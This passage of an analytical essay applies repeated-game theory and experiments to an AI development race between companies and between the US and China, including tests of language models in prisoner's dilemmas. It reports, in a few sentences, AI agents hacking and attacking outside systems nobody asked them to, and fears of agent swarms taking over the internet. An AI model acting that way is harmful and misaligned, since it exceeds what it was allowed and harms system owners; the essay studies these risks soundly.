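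A much longer experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Resilient Cooperators Stabilize Long-Run Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao et al., 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. The first race moved earlier for several days, but the unraveling stopped after about a week. Roughly 40 percent of the players were persistent cooperators, who kept choosing restraint until late in the game even though it cost them money.

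Persistent cooperators seem to matter more here than in the simulations of Embrey and colleagues, perhaps because they made up 40 percent of the population. A selfish player in a large population like this has a good chance of meeting a cooperator in the next game, so it benefits from continuing to hold back for a while. But two AI developers in a race face only each other, and if neither is a persistent cooperator, the share of cooperators in a wider population won't help them.

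People also ignore backward induction in the centipede game, where players take turns deciding whether to stop. *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) tested versions with four and six moves, in which the total money doubled each time a player let the game continue. The first player stopped at once in only 37 of 662 games, and both players let the game continue to the end in only 23. The rest ended in between, with players more likely to stop as the end approached.

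Evidence is mixed on whether people skilled at reasoning ahead behave differently. In *Field Centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009), chess grandmasters stopped at the first opportunity, but in *Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2011), chess players behaved much like ordinary subjects. Even a player who can work out the theory has reason to continue if the other player will probably continue too.

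### When chance decides the end

Many of these experiments have no comparison group with an uncertain ending, so they can't show how much a known ending matters. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared the two. In some sessions, each game continued after every round with probability ½ or ¾, so it lasted two or four rounds on average. In others, it lasted exactly two or exactly four. Subjects chose restraint more often in the games with random endings than in fixed-length games of the same average length. Their restraint also rose with the continuation probability, from about 9 percent of choices in single-round games to about 38 percent when that probability was ¾.

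*The Impact of the Termination Rule on Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma Experiment* (Normann and Wallace, 2012) found a much smaller effect in longer games. Average restraint didn't differ significantly between games with known, unknown and random endings. A known ending reduced restraint mainly in the last few rounds.

The two results are compatible. A breakdown in cooperation near the end lowers the average considerably in a game of two or four rounds, because the last few rounds are most of the game, but it hardly changes the average in a game of twenty or more. A technology race with only a few rounds, such as one where each round is a new generation of AI models, may be closer to Dal Bó's games.

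As the folk theorem suggests, a random ending doesn't guarantee restraint either. Embrey and colleagues note that in games with random endings, too, how much confidence a player needs in the partner predicts restraint better than whether restraint can be an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2018 survey of such games, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that strategies like tit-for-tat were among the most common and that people's willingness to take risks poorly predicted how they played.

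Some people seem to guess when the end will come even when they can't predict it. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had subjects play games with random endings against robots they knew were following grim trigger, which removed any doubt about the rival. First-round restraint was higher than predicted and increased with the chance of another round. But some subjects showed restraint at first and raced later, perhaps because they felt the game was about to end.

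If a game has the same chance of ending after every round, there is no basis for feeling that a long game must end soon. Rivals in a technology race could make the same mistake by treating a long wait for a breakthrough as evidence that it must be near. But in a real race, rivals may make progress during a long wait, so an outsider might find it hard to tell a mistake from a sound forecast.

In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked subjects to predict their partner's choices in games with known and random endings. Their predictions were generally right, and they expected behavior to change differently over the course of a game depending on the kind of ending. So people who show restraint early in a game with a known end may well expect restraint to fail later, but they seem to doubt that it will fail immediately.

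### A race for a prize

The closest test of a technology race is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which appeared in July 2026. Participants played online in pairs, each running a company and choosing between safe and unsafe development. The main analysis covers 338 participants. The race ended at random from the fifth round on, and the prize of 100 was worth £2.

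A participant who won or tied could still lose everything because of their own unsafe choices. The probability was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair. The next table shows the average earnings of two participants who always choose the same way, alongside the choices people made after the first round.

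| Maximum risk | Earnings if both are always safe | Earnings if both are always unsafe | Actual share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Participants chose unsafe development more than half the time, even when two players who always chose it would have lost nearly all their expected earnings. This is understandable under the rules, because a single unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize against a player who is always safe, as the half-step lead lasts to the finish. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that choice creates a 10 percent risk of losing everything but raises average earnings from 59 to about 99.

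The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Participants didn't choose safe development more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. Their choices in a separate gambling task also didn't predict how often they would choose unsafe development.

Participants chose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent than when it was 10 percent. But the researchers added the 10 percent version later, and its participants came from a different mix of countries. South Africans made up 69 percent of them, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version and 43 percent in the 90 percent version. An analysis that accounted for nationality and other characteristics found no significant effect of the maximum risk after the first round.

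In analyses the researchers hadn't planned in advance, the odds that a participant would choose unsafe development were about twice as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. This fits the reciprocal behavior seen in other experiments, but it doesn't prove that the rival's choice caused the participant's, because both depended on the earlier history of the race.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In a simple analysis, participants who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. In a more complicated analysis, participants who were behind were more likely to choose it, but only if they had just chosen safe development. When both players had just chosen safe development, each additional step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely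 statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices.

Under the stopping rule, any round from the fifth on might be the last, so the experiment could also show how people react to that possibility. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* doesn't report whether their choices changed in the fifth round.

*Humans Are More Diverse*, a later analysis of the same data, uses a statistical model to predict participants' choices. The round number accounts for 20 percent of the model's predictive weight, and the rival's last choice accounts for 48 percent. This suggests that choices varied with the round, but not that they became less safe from round 5 onward.

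### Language models in repeated games

Experimenters can run the same games with language models at little cost. The results show how particular models respond to particular prompts and aren't evidence about how states would behave. They matter mainly because people increasingly use such models for advice and may let them negotiate.

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 the same payoffs as in the running example and labeled the two choices L and R. Each model played ten-round games against the other four and a copy of itself.

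When the prompt specified at least ten rounds, all the models showed restraint in every round. When it specified exactly ten, only GPT-5 ever raced, and only in the last round. The other four could have gained 2 by racing in that round, which requires no backward induction. Because they didn't take even this first step of the unraveling argument, their restraint is not a solution to it.

Small changes in the prompt had a much larger effect. In a separate test where the prompt didn't give the length of the game, Pal and colleagues added one sentence asking the models to get more points than the other agent, and four of the five switched to racing in every round. When told to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five did so, apart from some hesitation in the opening round. A race for a decisive prize is easy to describe as a contest to beat the other side, so models may not show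 the restraint there that they showed under neutral wording.

The models also responded differently to uncertain endings. As the chance that each round would be the last rose from 1 to 50 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro became less willing to show restraint, and GPT-5 became less willing to return to restraint after a breakdown. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 didn't change.

The contrast was even sharper in an earlier tournament. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put small models from Google and OpenAI into a population of 24 players, most of which followed fixed rules such as tit-for-tat. After each of the first four phases, copies of the more successful strategies replaced some of the less successful players. The payoffs were again those of the running example.

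| Chance of ending after each round | Restraint by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Restraint by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

With these payoffs and no prize, mutual restraint can't be an equilibrium once the chance of the game ending exceeds 50 percent, so theory predicts the collapse of Gemini's restraint at 75 percent. Gemini then grew to about two-thirds of the population, while the OpenAI model disappeared.

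The OpenAI model probably showed more restraint because most of its choices were opening moves, made before any partner could have provoked it, rather than because it had grown more trusting. When each round has a 75 percent chance of being the last, games average only 1.3 rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each version of the tournament only once, and later models have replaced the ones they tested.

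In the race with a prize of 100, the models differed from one another as much as they differed from people. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time over the first five rounds. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73 and 83 percent for three Gemini models.

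A model can have a similar average to people without playing like them. GPT-5.4-nano came very close to the human average, but the rival's last choice, which was the best predictor of what people would do, was a poor predictor of what the model would do. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, while the human averages hardly varied with the risk.

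Such choices may not reflect strategy if the model cannot follow the race. The same study tested this ability in only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which is small and was not among those compared with people. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time.

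Those failures matter for unraveling because backward induction requires knowing where the race stands and what each choice will lead to. A model that fails to track the score may choose safely for reasons unrelated to the future. Larger models may do much better on such questions, but we can't tell from their choices alone. Giving Qwen2.5-7B a card with the immediate consequences of each choice raised its share of unsafe choices from 52 to 61 percent, so at least some of its restraint may have come from not working out those consequences.

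### What a larger prize would do

Most of these experiments had no prize at all. The measure that best explains first-round restraint in them gives some idea of what a prize would do. In a ten-round version of the running example with a carried lead, a developer choosing between grim trigger and constant racing needs a confidence in its rival of

(1 + V/2) / 17.

The required confidence is 6 percent with no prize, 35 percent when the prize V is 10, and 65 percent when V is 20. Once V exceeds 32, no amount of confidence is enough. A prize of about 27 would raise the requirement to 85 percent, and at that level first-round restraint fell to about 20 percent among the subjects of Embrey and colleagues. A prize of 27 is less than the 30 that each developer would earn from ten rounds of mutual restraint, and far below the 200 that might represent a decisive advantage.

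This extrapolates from a four-round game without a prize, so the exact figure means little. Still, it suggests that the slow unraveling seen in the laboratory is a poor guide to races with high stakes. Restraint lasted longest where players lost very little by racing too late, which is no longer the case when leads carry over between rounds and the race ends with a decisive prize.

The AI race experiment comes closer, since its prize was about eleven times what a participant would earn from nine rounds of mutual restraint. But it had no version with a smaller prize or a known last round, so it can't show how much the size of the prize or a known ending matters. As in the model of Han and colleagues, mutual racing also paid more per round than mutual restraint, which makes the choices hard to compare with those in a prisoner's dilemma. The losers also only missed out on £2 and had no reason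 to fear what the winner would do next.

Experience may be an even larger difference. Laboratory subjects learned to race earlier by playing dozens of games and seeing what happened when a partner raced first. Companies and governments competing for a decisive prize won't get that practice, but they can reason through the race beforehand, rehearse it in war games and ask advisers who know the theory. If they conclude that the other side has done the same, they may race as early as the experienced subjects were slowly learning to.

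## Whether transformative AI makes the end feel close

How early rivals give up restraint depends on when they think the race will end, and on what they think their rivals expect. One possible end is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If that end already feels close, restraint between AI companies, or between the United States and China, may be unraveling now. Four things would have to be true:

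- Decision-makers expect the race to finish soon.
- They expect the finish to be decisive.
- Each believes that its rivals expect the same.
- A near finish takes away more of the value of future cooperation than it adds in fear of a shared disaster.

### Who expects a finish soon

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that powerful AI could be one or two years away, but could also be considerably further out. To illustrate such AI, he asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027.

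By September, Amodei (2026) was more worried. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His forecast of a disaster doesn't imply that anyone is about to win the race.

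*Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed in July 2026, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. In a paper in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage predicted that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027.

These forecasts are based partly on how quickly models have improved at long tasks. Amodei's January essay cites METR's assessment that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50 percent reliability. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours. But a system that can do days of work alone might transform an industry without giving its owner power over rivals, and none of these forecasts gives a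 date for a decisive advantage.

Some of these warnings also come from people who may profit from being believed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic called for a pause days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, and that skeptics see such warnings as business strategy. Even an exaggerated warning can set off a race if rivals believe it.

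Officials have been vaguer about timing. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, President Trump thinks AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution, but this doesn't indicate when he expects that to happen. In September 2026, Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. Because the new term covers today's products, an American official who talks about a super intelligence race isn't necessarily predicting a machine far smarter than people.

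President Xi Jinping visited Washington that month. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts his remark that AI must develop under human control with Trump's repeated dismissal of fears that it could threaten humanity. Neither position implies a date for the end of the race. The beliefs of Xi, Trump and their advisers matter most in a race between states, but it is not known how soon they privately expect it to end.

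### Turning a date into a yearly chance

Forecasters often give a median, the date by which they think a breakthrough is as likely as not. If the chance is the same every year and the median is *n* years away, the yearly arrival chance is

*q* = 1 − 0.5^(1/*n*).

The next table applies this to the running example, with one-year rounds and a carried lead. Restraint can then survive a prize of up to 4/*q* − 8. The last column assumes a prize of only 5, which is what a developer earns in one year of racing alone. It shows how likely the rival must be to follow grim trigger if it would otherwise always race.

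| Median | Yearly arrival chance | Largest prize restraint can bear | Confidence needed for a prize of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.7% | 52 | 13% |
| 5 years | 12.9% | 23 | 28% |
| 2 years | 29.3% | 6 | 91% |

A shorter forecast therefore matters a great deal when the prize is modest, but may make no difference when it is decisive. With a prize of 200, restraint is possible only if the median is at least 36 years away. Developers who expected such a prize in ten years would already be racing, so moving the date to two years wouldn't change what they did. If only the final round counts, the three limits are about 770, 177 and 19, and a prize of 200 allows restraint with a median of ten years but not five.

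The limits also depend on how quickly each developer sees what the other has done. If rounds last three months instead of a year, and the payoffs shrink in proportion, the limit for a two-year median rises from about 6 to about 10 years' worth of the original units. Amodei's September plan would put outside evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's, which could shorten the delay before each developer sees the other's actions.

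A forecast with a short median can also have a long tail. Amodei's January forecast, one or two years or considerably longer, resembles an even bet between two cases. If the breakthrough has a 50 percent chance of arriving each year in one case, taking two years on average, and a 2 percent chance in the other, taking 50 years, the median falls in the fourth year. With a constant yearly chance and a four-year median, the largest bearable prize would be 17. But with a carried lead, the limit depends on the average length of the race, which is 26 years here, so the largest bearable prize is 96.

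Much of that extra room comes from payoffs decades away, which impatient developers hardly count. If they value each year at 0.9 of the one before, the limit drops from 96 to 23, compared with 13 when the chance is constant. News of faster progress can also lower the limit by making a long race less likely. Once developers put the chance of the fast case at 90 percent, the limit for patient developers falls to 19. So a leader who thinks the race will last perhaps two years, or perhaps much longer, may have good reason for restraint until the evidence starts to rule out a long race.

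### Whether rivals expect the same thing

American AI companies know a good deal about each other's expectations, partly because their leaders and employees keep publishing them. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

Common knowledge of the companies' beliefs can strengthen or weaken restraint. If each company knows that the others fear a disaster, it has more reason to trust them to hold back. But if each also knows that the others expect the race to end within two years, the companies lose the private doubts about when it will end that can otherwise sustain restraint.

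It is harder to tell what governments expect. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In the RAND collection, Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, even if they are wrong. American officials who think that Chinese leaders expect a decisive finish therefore have a reason to race, even if neither government expects one.

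Berkowitz noted in September that China lacked a debate about slowing down. Chinese leaders might be silent because they think the end of the race is far away, or because they think it is near and intend to win.

The two governments have at least agreed to talk. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the White House and China's State Council. They describe a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with an exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Officials could use the talks to correct a mistaken belief that the other side expects to win soon, but the talks might also confirm that belief if it is correct.

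In the same RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states can easily misjudge each other. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Her argument is about war by miscalculation, though, and a race that is less likely to cause a war could still give neither side any reason to be careful with the technology.

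### Whether there is a finish line

James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, doubts that reaching AGI first would settle a rivalry between nuclear powers. To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, the winner would need either a first strike that reliably destroyed the rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The rival could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks more thoroughly, or hide smuggled warheads in the attacker's country, where even a perfect missile defense couldn't stop them.

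Fearon uses North Korea to show how nuclear weapons can protect a weak state. It has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy by comparison, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A nuclear-armed state would still have that security even if AGI made a rival's economy grow enormously.

Institutions would slow the winner down as well. Even if AGI produced a brilliant design for drone swarms, people would still have to build factories, change production and train forces, which involves thousands of decisions by organizations with conflicting interests. Fearon sees firm limits on how far intelligence alone can overcome these obstacles. If he is right, the race may not end at a single moment, because rivals could copy and respond while the leader was still putting its ideas to use.

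In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raises a related objection. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, but he asks how a marginal lead in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

Fearon allows for exceptions. A state that could disable its enemy's military communications while protecting its own might gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a while. Better targeting might help China seize Taiwan, for example. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that act as threats in their own right. His argument applies only to states that have nuclear weapons or can get them, not to companies.

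Even between nuclear powers, a surviving loser can stop the unraveling only if it can make the winner regret having raced. A nuclear threat is believable from a government that is about to fall, but hardly believable as punishment for skipping safety tests. Fearon's argument therefore supports restraint mainly because it implies that the prize is smaller and defeat less frightening, and much less because it implies that the loser has a usable way to retaliate.

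Leaders may also race toward an endpoint that doesn't exist. Fearon finds it plausible that shorter timelines would be more destabilizing because they would raise the risk of panicked responses.

It is hard to tell from AI companies' valuations whether investors expect a decisive prize soon. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic had had two consecutive profitable quarters, so nearly all of its value must come from future profits. An investor might pay such a price for decades of profits in a shared market, or for a chance at a winner-take-all prize in two years.

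Investors would consider such prices for two rivals at once, which fits a shared market slightly better than a winner-take-all race, where at least one of the companies would end up nearly worthless. But investors who don't know which company will win might buy shares in both. Shareholders also might not be able to collect a truly decisive prize. Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

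### Fear of disaster and a shorter future

Even leaders who expect a decisive finish soon may hold back if the danger feels close too. Suppose that once either developer has raced, the breakthrough will cost both of them an average of *c* when it arrives. In the running example with a carried lead, a developer that races first then expects 5 + *p*/*q* + V − *c*, while restraint is still worth 3/*q* + V/2. Restraint is at least as good when

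V ≤ 4/*q* − 8 + 2*c*.

When the median forecast falls from ten years to two, 4/*q* falls by about 46. To keep restraint equally secure, the expected loss, *c*, must therefore rise by 23, almost as much as a developer earns in eight years of mutual restraint. But if each developer would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the probability of disaster would have to rise by only 2.3 percentage points.

Whether nearness hurts or helps therefore depends on the size of the disaster a company fears. The lost future probably matters more than a small increase in perceived danger if the company fears a lawsuit and a bad year, but if it fears human extinction, that small increase outweighs the lost future.

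Amodei gives another reason restraint might become more attractive near the end. He thinks a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the risks from the weak models of the time. He thinks they can learn a lot from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. In the simple race, by contrast, a round of restraint is worth the same whenever it occurs.

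A slowdown would also give rivals more reason to keep to it, because it would delay the end of the race. Suppose the median arrival date for transformative AI is four years away if both developers restrain but two years away once either has raced. Patient developers can then sustain restraint with a prize of up to about 23, compared with 6 if the median is two years away whatever they do.

In the American debate, people who expect very fast progress often ask for restraint. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi observes that opponents of the July statement want AI to go fast, but that what they mean by fast is "not all that fast", though it would be extraordinary by historical standards. This pattern is only weak evidence against the idea that short horizons mainly lead to racing, because people who already want restraint have a reason to stress how little time is left.

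### Signs that the endgame has begun

Some recent conduct by AI companies looks like the start of an endgame. Anthropic made some of its safety commitments depend on what competitors do. Brundage argues that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. According to Basu, The New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

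None of this requires anyone to believe in a last round. To win customers, companies that expect to compete for decades may also release products too early, and a rule of matching competitors makes more sense in a long race than in the last round of a short one. Corner-cutting would be better evidence of unraveling if it got worse as the expected finish approached, in companies whose ordinary commercial pressures had not changed.

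Race rhetoric comes closer to showing a belief that the end is near. Anthropic has published two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028 and argued that democracies must lead in AI. It says the task now is not to squander America's advantage. But this is the language of pre-emption, which doesn't depend on 2028 being the last round.

### Signs of restraint

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh). Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

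These remarks were only talk, and they don't show which game the companies are playing. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, everyone prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. It would have been more revealing to ask Hassabis whether he would keep to a pause if he could break it without being caught.

The July statement was also talk, and most of its signatories probably don't set their companies' pace. They asked the U.S. government to help with reciprocity by supporting an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown, but signing the statement was not itself an act of reciprocity.

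Berkowitz (2026) recalls in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that OpenAI said in August it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. Such a delay can lose a company money and time. The decision shows that risk can outweigh speed, even without a promise from a competitor. But OpenAI was responding to a danger in its own model, so the decision doesn't show that it would slow down because a rival did.

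An incident also contributed to Amodei's call in September to slow down. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei said that this event, which he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, and the recent acceleration had changed his mind. Incidents can make leaders more afraid of disaster without changing when they expect the race to end, which may explain why calls for restraint grew louder as forecast timelines shortened.

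OpenAI's promise in September to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators came closest to reciprocity. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators. Giving evaluators access is a much smaller concession than slowing down, so matching it is an easy test of reciprocity. The access could still matter, because companies need to see each other's restraint before they can respond to it.

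Critics explained Amodei's proposal differently. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it down. If its lead carries over, a leader that persuades everyone to slow down equally stays ahead and takes the whole prize. Its support for a slowdown is therefore weak evidence that it would give anything up, and agreement from a competitor that is behind would be more informative.

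Elon Musk's endorsement seemed to meet that description. Earlier in the year, a skeptic had told Scientific American that Musk would never slow down, but in September Musk wrote that Amodei was right. However, Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centers, and Musk's endorsement of a slowdown doesn't mean he will slow down.

At the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu describes it as a deliberately light-touch, single-page document that sets out four layers of checks, some of which outside evaluators and independent boards would carry out. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing, while Amodei called it only a start. A company loses very little by breaking a moral promise in the last round of a race, so the accord would have to lead to inspections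 or laws before it could stop an unraveling.

In his November essay, Amodei asks for such laws, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Legislation could change the payoffs for American companies in every round, including the last. No comparable authority can bind the United States and China, and on competition between them Amodei's position is much closer to racing. He considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He supports talks with China on safety but also wants the United States to maintain export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. Those controls may give American companies a longer lead and so more room to slow down. They may also convince Chinese leaders that the United States expects the race to end and intends to win it.
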